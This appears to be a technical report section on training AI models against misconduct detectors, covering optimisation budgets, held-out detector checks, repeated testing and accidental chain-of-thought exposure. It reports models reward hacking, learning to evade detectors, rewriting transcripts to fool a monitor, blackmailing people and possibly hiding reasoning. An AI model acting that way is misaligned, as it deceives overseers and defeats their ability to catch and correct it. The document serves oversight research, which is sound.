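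### Clymer's conjecture about short training

A cap on gradient steps would be easier to justify if detectors could lose accuracy only slowly. Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, thinks it plausible that a few steps can weaken a detector only by a limited amount, and that making it useless might take many hundreds. If so, a model moving towards undetected misconduct would first go through stages where it misbehaved and the detector still caught it. It would earn less reward at those stages, so training would tend to reverse the change.

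Clymer (2025), in *Does training against misalignment remove it?*, also expects "propensities" to "flip faster than capabilities". On this view, a model caught misbehaving would stop misbehaving before it learned to hide it. If both conjectures are right, a short training run could remove the misbehaviour and leave the detector working.

The Aether experiment gives some indirect support for this, since the detectors that degraded usually did so gradually. But the argument is weaker if the model already produces an occasional disguised hack. Training then only has to make that hack more common, and the model need not go through a stage of heavily penalised behaviour. Evasion began this way in Wong and colleagues' probe runs.

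Earlier training can also prepare a model to change suddenly, so a small number of steps does not by itself guarantee a small change. Researchers have built models that pass standard safety tests but lie and answer harmful questions after one gradient step on harmless data. These models were designed to change this way, and the researchers measured their behaviour, not the loss of a detector's accuracy.

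To test the conjecture, researchers could start with a model whose hacks the detector catches. They would train some copies with the ordinary penalised reward and others to keep hacking while lowering their suspicion scores. After 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 steps at the same learning rate, they would use hidden tests to find the hacks and measure the detector's recall. The conjecture would gain support if even the copies trained to evade the detector needed hundreds of steps to do so. It would be useful only if ordinary training removed most of the hacking well before then.

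### Rare failures within a small KL budget

KL divergence is an average, so a small value can hide a large change in rare behaviour. If training raises the probability of a behaviour from q to a and leaves the relative frequencies of everything else alone, then

KL = a·ln(a/q) + (1 − a)·ln[(1 − a)/(1 − q)]

Suppose a model sabotages the user's code in one attempt in a million, and training raises this to one in 100. The KL divergence from the original model is only 0.08 nats, compared with 1.84 nats for choosing the best of 16 attempts (best-of-16). At 1.84 nats, reinforcement learning could raise the rate of a hack from one in 10,000 to 26%, while best-of-16 could raise it only to 0.16%.

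Training can also concentrate the change on a few prompts. Making a one-in-10,000 behaviour certain on one prompt takes a KL divergence of 9.2 nats, but if this happens on only 1% of prompts and the rest are unchanged, the average is 0.09 nats. A developer should therefore check the divergence on individual prompts as well as the average.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the reward as true usefulness plus an error. They prove that if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that very large values are rare but not exponentially rare, a model can get an arbitrarily high average reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original model while being no more useful than the original.

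The model does this by giving rewards above some high level t a probability of about 1/t, which adds at least 1 to the average. If such rewards originally had probability 1/t³, the divergence is 0.08 nats when t is 100 and 0.002 nats when t is 10,000. If their original probability was e^(−t), a light tail, the divergence stays near 1 nat and this method fails.

Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents this, and the two open reward models they examined appeared light-tailed. The penalised reward R_task − λP is also bounded, because suspicion never exceeds 1, so their theorem does not apply to it directly. But the harm from a missed failure is not bounded in this way. One act of sabotage in 100 attempts could outweigh all the improvement in the other 99 while barely changing the average suspicion score or the KL divergence.

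Where the developer applies the KL limit also matters. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* proposes penalising changes in the model's predictions for the words of the prompt, but not changes in its responses. In three tasks where ordinary training produced hack rates of up to 100%, this penalty kept them below 3%. The method uses no detector, so it could reduce hacking without any additional training against one.

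### Setting the budget from a pilot run

None of the formulas gives the right budget for a new model and detector, so the developer has to measure it. The pilot needs tasks with ground-truth labels, such as hidden tests for code, and should use the same detector, training method, learning rate and λ as the main run. The developer trains several copies well past the likely stopping point, along with control runs that have no penalty, and measures missed hacks at regular intervals. One of the penalised runs might look like this, with a false positive rate of 2% throughout:

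| Steps | KL (nats) | Hacks | Recall | Attempts flagged | Missed hacks, as a share of all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40% | 95% | 39% | 2.0% |
| 100 | 0.5 | 20% | 93% | 20% | 1.4% |
| 200 | 2 | 10% | 88% | 11% | 1.2% |
| 300 | 4.5 | 12% | 60% | 9% | 4.8% |
| 400 | 8 | 30% | 10% | 4% | 27% |

Flags fall throughout training, but missed hacks increase after step 200. The developer should use the earliest such turning point in any pilot run, because missed hacks may start to increase just as early in the main run. If that point is step 200, at 2 nats, stopping at half the distance d gives a budget of 0.5 nats, or about 100 steps. This leaves twice as many hacks as at step 200, but the detector still catches 93% of them.

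The measurements need many labels. With 5,000 labelled attempts at each checkpoint, the developer would find about 70 missed hacks at step 100 and 60 at step 200, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The increase to 240 at step 300 would clearly be real. A failure that never appears in 5,000 attempts could still have a rate of up to about 0.06%, at 95% confidence, so the pilot cannot rule out rare sabotage.

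The developer stops the main run at 0.5 nats or 100 steps, whichever comes first, or earlier if the divergence on any prompt goes well beyond its level at the same point in the pilot. If hacking is still too common, the developer should change the tasks or improve the detector and run a new pilot, since extending the budget would defeat its purpose. The pilot does not use the held-out detector, and the developer needs a separate limit on how often to consult it.

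Running the pilot on a smaller model would take less compute. Gao and colleagues' results give some support for doing this, since their language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached the highest true reward at nearly the same KL divergence. But Cundy and Gleave expect larger models to learn from fewer successful evasions. If so, a limit set using a small model would allow too much training of a larger one.

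## Accepting or rejecting a model with a second detector

When training stops at its budget, the developer has a model that does well on the detectors in the reward, and a held-out detector that has had no influence on it. The developer should decide before training what result on the held-out detector counts as a pass, because after an expensive training run a doubtful result can easily start to look good enough.

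### The procedure in order

Suppose the developer wants to use the coding model on tasks that have no hidden tests. They set aside 500 such tasks for the final check and a separate set of exercises with hidden tests to measure how well the held-out detector works.

1. Before training, the developer writes down how to set the threshold (for example, at the score that 2% of honest attempts exceed), how many flags to allow, the lowest acceptable recall and how many models to test before giving up.
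2. The developer measures spillover by running the held-out detector on saved outputs from the pilot that set the optimisation budget. If recall falls below the minimum, they change the detectors before the main run.
3. The developer trains the model within its budget and leaves the held-out detector switched off.
4. The developer resets the threshold by the written method, measures recall on new labelled attempts and runs the detector on the 500 tasks.
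5. The developer accepts the model if recall is high enough and the flags are within the limit. They discard it if there are too many flags and a review confirms the misconduct. If recall is too low, or most of the flagged work turns out to be honest, they investigate.

With a 2% false positive rate, an honest model gets 10 flags on average in 500 attempts, and a limit of 14 passes about 92% of honest models. The chance that a dishonest model passes depends on recall and on how often it hacks:

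| Share of attempts that are hacks | Chance of passing at 83% recall | Chance of passing at 15% recall |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 4% | 78% |
| 10% | below 0.1% | 32% |
| 30% | below 0.1% | below 1% |

A detector that has lost most of its recall would still catch a model that hacks constantly, but it would pass most models that hack only occasionally.

### What a pass is worth after spillover

MacDermott's 50% chance that a passing model is aligned assumes that 10% of all models are aligned, and that 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones pass. Let q be the share of misaligned models that pass the held-out detector after the developer has trained on another detector. Then

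P(aligned | pass) = (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × q)

| q | Chance that a passing model is aligned | Average runs needed for a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 5.6 |
| 20% | 33% | 3.7 |
| 40% | 20% | 2.2 |
| 90% | 10% | 1.1 |

If spillover raises q from 10% to 40%, the developer's confidence in a passing model should fall from 50% to 20%. But models would pass more than twice as often, so a developer who only counts passes would think training was going better. Training on the first detector may also increase the share of models that are aligned, but that share would have to rise from 10% to about 31% to bring the confidence back to 50%.

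Spillover can also make honest work look suspicious, as in the Aether run where the model kept praising its own code. If only 30% of aligned models pass and q stays at 10%, a passing model has a 25% chance of being aligned, and the developer needs 8.3 runs on average to get a model that passes.

A pilot gives only a rough estimate of q, because q is a share of models and each pilot model counts once, however many attempts it makes. If the held-out detector catches ten misaligned pilot models out of ten, q could be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence, and a model that passed would then have only a 28% chance of being aligned. The developer would need 29 misaligned pilot models, all caught, to show that q is at most 10%. Even 29 might not be enough if the pilot models differ only in their random seeds, since they may all misbehave in the same way.

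### Resetting the threshold after training

If training has lowered every score by the same amount, as in the earlier example where recall fell to 15%, a model that hacks in 10% of its attempts would pass about 99% of the time at the old threshold. It would get about 7 or 8 flags in 500 attempts, fewer than an honest model got before training. It would fail if the threshold were reset.

If only the hacks' scores have fallen, the detector has degraded and resetting does not help. The developer should treat the detector's result as missing, even if it raises few flags.

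To reset the threshold, the developer needs about 750 honest attempts from the trained model, which is enough to estimate a 2% false positive rate to within 1 percentage point. They should measure recall on cases they didn't use to set the threshold. They should also keep to the written method, because someone who can choose the threshold after seeing the flags can make almost any model pass.

### How many labelled cases the check needs

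The 95% margin of error on a measured recall r, from n labelled hacks, is about 1.96·√[r(1 − r)/n]. It is widest when r is 0.5, so to get within 10 percentage points the developer needs at most

n = 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.1² ≈ 96

hacks. Getting within 5 points takes about 384. Finding 96 hacks takes about 4,800 labelled attempts if the model hacks 2% of the time. The developer could prompt the model to hack in order to get more examples, but the detector may find those easier to catch.

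If the developer finds no failures in n attempts, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/n. This is the rate p at which the chance of seeing no failures, (1 − p)ⁿ, is 5%, because ln 0.05 is about −3. With no failures in 3,000 attempts, for example, the rate could still be 0.1%, or 1,000 failures in a million uses.

That limit assumes that the developer would have noticed every failure. If the detector catches only a share r of them (its recall), the limit becomes 3/(rn). After 3,000 attempts with no detected failures, the limit is therefore 0.2% at 50% recall and 1% at 10% recall. With a 2% false positive rate, the developer would also have to review about 60 false alarms by hand before concluding that there had been no failures. If the detector never catches a certain kind of failure, the developer can't put a limit on its rate, however many attempts they run.

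### Testing one model after another

Suppose none of the developer's training ideas works, and each misaligned model has a 10% chance of passing. The chance that at least one of ten models passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. A developer who keeps trying until a model passes will therefore probably accept a misaligned one within ten tries, even though the detector is as accurate on the tenth model as on the first.

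The developer could allow for this by making each test stricter. If only 1% of misaligned models pass each time, the chance of at least one false pass in ten tries falls to just under 10%. But if the overall scores of aligned and misaligned models are normally distributed with equal spread, the share of aligned models that pass also falls, from 90% to 59%.

So far the developer has only discarded models and drawn new ones. If they instead study what the detector flagged, adjust the training method and test again, the pass rate of misaligned models can rise with each try. If the rate starts at 10% and rises by 5 percentage points each time, the chance of a false pass within ten tries is 98%.

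A test in Anthropic's April 2026 risk update for Claude Mythos Preview, one of its most capable models, gives an idea of how much this kind of feedback can help. The company took reward hacks that its training monitor reliably caught and had the model rewrite the transcripts to make detection less likely. With one attempt, detection rates fell by 1–60%, but the monitor still caught every hack often enough for Anthropic to rate it a severe issue. When the model had up to ten rounds of five rewrites and could see the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% of the hacks fell below that level. Anthropic considers the second condition unrealistically adversarial because it does not train against this monitor. The model was also deliberately trying to avoid detection, unlike a developer adjusting a training method.

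Anthropic says that its monitoring and audits influence training indirectly, and it tries to limit this by using three separate sets of data. It keeps the monitoring and audits as a test set. When they reveal a problem, the company builds a small fixed evaluation that reproduces it and tests fixes against that evaluation, using training data from a third source. It spent several months developing fixes to stop models from blackmailing people when acting as agents, with training data very unlike the evaluation. It has deliberately left some behaviours alone, such as whistleblowing, because it has not studied their causes closely enough. Separating the data in this way is much safer than adjusting the model until it passes the final test, but the test set still determines which problems get fixed, and any behaviour it misses stays in the model.

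### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

Repeated testing can make a check less reliable because the developer may end up fitting the model to the particular 500 tasks or to the detector's blind spots. Statistical methods can control the first problem.

A developer who chooses all the models before seeing any results can test many of them with few extra tasks. The chance that any of k measured flag rates is wrong by more than ε is at most 2k·exp(−2ε²n), where n is the number of tasks. Measuring every rate to within 10 percentage points at 95% confidence takes 185 tasks for one model and 415 for 100 models. This bound no longer applies once the result for one model affects the choice of the next.

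Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated how reusing held-out data can inflate measured accuracy. They generated 10,000 training cases and 10,000 held-out cases with random labels, so no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%. Their simulated analyst kept the variables that correlated with the labels in the same direction in both sets, combined the 500 strongest into a classifier and tested it on the same held-out cases, where it was over 63% accurate. A developer could make the same mistake by keeping every small change to training that happened to lower the held-out flag rate and then measuring the combined effect on the same tasks.

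Their solution, the reusable holdout, uses an algorithm called Thresholdout to control what the analyst learns. The analyst asks for the average of some quantity, and the algorithm compares its values on the training and held-out cases. If the two are close, the algorithm returns the training value, so the analyst learns only that they are close. Otherwise it returns the held-out value with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. The algorithm stops answering when the budget runs out.

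Dwork and colleagues prove that, with enough held-out cases and while the budget lasts, all the answers will probably be close to the true averages, even if each question depends on earlier answers. For 100 questions, a budget of ten and answers within 10 percentage points at 95% confidence, their theorem requires about 14 million held-out cases. They did not intend the theorem's constants for practical use, and in their simulation, looser settings prevented overfitting with only 10,000 held-out cases.

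*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) presents a simpler method, designed for machine-learning competitions in which entrants repeatedly submit predictions and see their scores. The Ladder publishes a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. After k submissions tested on n cases, the error in the best score is at most of order (log k / n)^(1/3). With an ordinary leaderboard, the error can grow with √k. Going from 100 to 10,000 submissions could therefore multiply the ordinary leaderboard's error by ten, but would raise the Ladder's limit by about 26%.

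Reuse does not always cause this much trouble. When Blum and Hardt applied the Ladder to 1,785 submissions from a real competition, the rankings hardly changed because there had been little overfitting. They suggest that people who only check whether a new submission clearly beats the last one are in effect already using the Ladder. Sharing one test among several teams requires more care. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of cases the Ladder needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts, so ten teams would need about ten times as many cases as one.

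A developer who only has to accept or reject models can reveal even less. Dwork and colleagues also show that short answers limit overfitting because they leave few possible histories of results. If the developer learns only "pass" or "fail" and stops at the first pass, a tenth test can follow only one history, nine failures in a row. The chance that any of the ten models passes because of a lucky choice of tasks is then at most ten times the chance for one. If the developer instead saw flag rates as whole percentages, nine results could form about 10¹⁸ histories, each leading to a different tenth model.

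These guarantees cover errors from using a finite sample of tasks. They only ensure that a detector's average on the sample is close to its average on all similar tasks, so they cannot correct its systematic errors. In the earlier example, the model hacked in 30% of 1,000 attempts after training, but the detector flagged only 4.4%, and it would have flagged about the same share of a larger sample. Thresholdout or the Ladder could report the 4.4% accurately, but neither would correct it to 30%.

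The 65% chance of a false pass also comes from this kind of error, so neither method would reduce it. If tasks are easy to produce, a simpler way for the developer to avoid overfitting to them is to use a new set for each model. But if the same detector scores the new tasks, it will still miss the same kinds of misbehaviour.

### Checking during training or only at the end

A developer who checks the held-out detector only at the end of training may finish the whole run before discovering that the detector no longer works. Detectors seem to degrade gradually, so a few checks during training would be more likely to catch the decline. But the Aether researchers warned that such checks can easily turn into optimising against the held-out detector.

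Even choosing among checkpoints can do this. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true flag rate of 5%, and the developer tests each on 500 tasks and keeps the one with the fewest flags. If the sampling errors are independent, the chosen checkpoint's measured rate will average about 3.5%, although its true rate is still 5%. Testing it on new tasks would remove this error. But if some checkpoints get fewer flags because they hide their hacks better, the developer will tend to pick one of those, and testing on new tasks will not reveal the hidden hacks.

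A developer with two held-out detectors can use one for a few scheduled checks during training and save the other for the end. The first should be used only to decide whether to stop the run, because changing the settings in response to its results and continuing would make that detector part of the training method. The developer can also save outputs at each checkpoint and run the final detector on them after deciding whether to accept the model. This would show when the detector began to fail, which could help in planning the next run.

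If the developer has only one held-out detector, it is probably better to save it for the end of training and rely on hidden tests until then. An exception would be a run in which the model could do serious harm before training ends, since catching misbehaviour early would justify some loss of confidence in the final check.

### Accidental exposure

All of this assumes that the held-out detector stayed out of training. Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to its report on Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025 to clarify that it had still not trained on the model's chain of thought. But the company later disclosed that technical errors had exposed the reasoning of several newer models to the systems that assign rewards. OpenAI disclosed a similar problem in 2026.

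The last column below gives the chance that at least one of 100 randomly chosen grader inputs would have contained the model's reasoning:

| Model | Reported exposure | Chance of finding it in 100 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, first error | under 0.01% of samples, near the end of training | under 1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes | over 99.9% |
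| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% of trajectories | 78% |

The Mythos error affected computer interface tasks, office tasks, and a few science and engineering tasks. It also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research adds an earlier case, Claude Opus 4, where Anthropic seems to have been unclear about whether it wanted to avoid training on the reasoning at all.

Anthropic says it is uncertain how much the error changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, but thinks the error may have affected the model's ability to keep secrets or to reason without writing its thoughts down. In one test, replacing the model's written reasoning with a paraphrase did not make it worse at mathematics. This is evidence that the model was not using a private code when reasoning about mathematics, but the test cannot show whether it had learned to leave things out of its written reasoning.

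OpenAI built an automated system to search past training runs, found that some had let the grader see the model's reasoning, and then looked for damage. According to Redwood Research's review, letting the grader see the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the grader's scores. The models' monitorability score, a measure from Guan and colleagues, stayed fairly constant through the affected training. OpenAI repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant, but not for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and found no effect on the monitorability score. In separate experiments, it deliberately trained on chains of thought, and the properties it measured did not change substantially. All but one of these experiments used more affected samples than any of the released models had.

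Redwood thought this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the exposure would otherwise have caused. But two graders that cannot see the reasoning might disagree 3% of the time just because their prompts differ, so the comparison could miss a 1% effect of seeing the reasoning. A model might also have mentioned dangerous goals in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, lost reward for it and learned to stop, with no change in its monitorability score. Redwood put the chance that training had suppressed something like this at perhaps 3%. It thought monitors would probably still catch such a model if it tried to do damage, but the developer would have lost early evidence of its goals.

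Large exposures should be easy to prevent. Redwood estimates that noticing the 8% error would have taken a few hours, and that building a fairly reliable process for catching faulty training tasks would have taken a couple of weeks. Random samples are much less useful for finding small errors. The developer would have to inspect about 30,000 samples to have a 95% chance of finding an error that affects 0.01% of them. Redwood suggests an automated test that changes only the reasoning in a transcript and checks whether the reward changes. It also suggests auditing the end of training more closely, because even a small exposure then might affect the final model.

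If an audit finds an exposure, the developer should treat any monitor that reads the reasoning as a trained-against detector and use a different one for the final check. Fixing the error before the next run may not make the monitor trustworthy again, because developers sometimes train new models on the outputs of older ones, and the new model could inherit the older one's tendency to leave things out.
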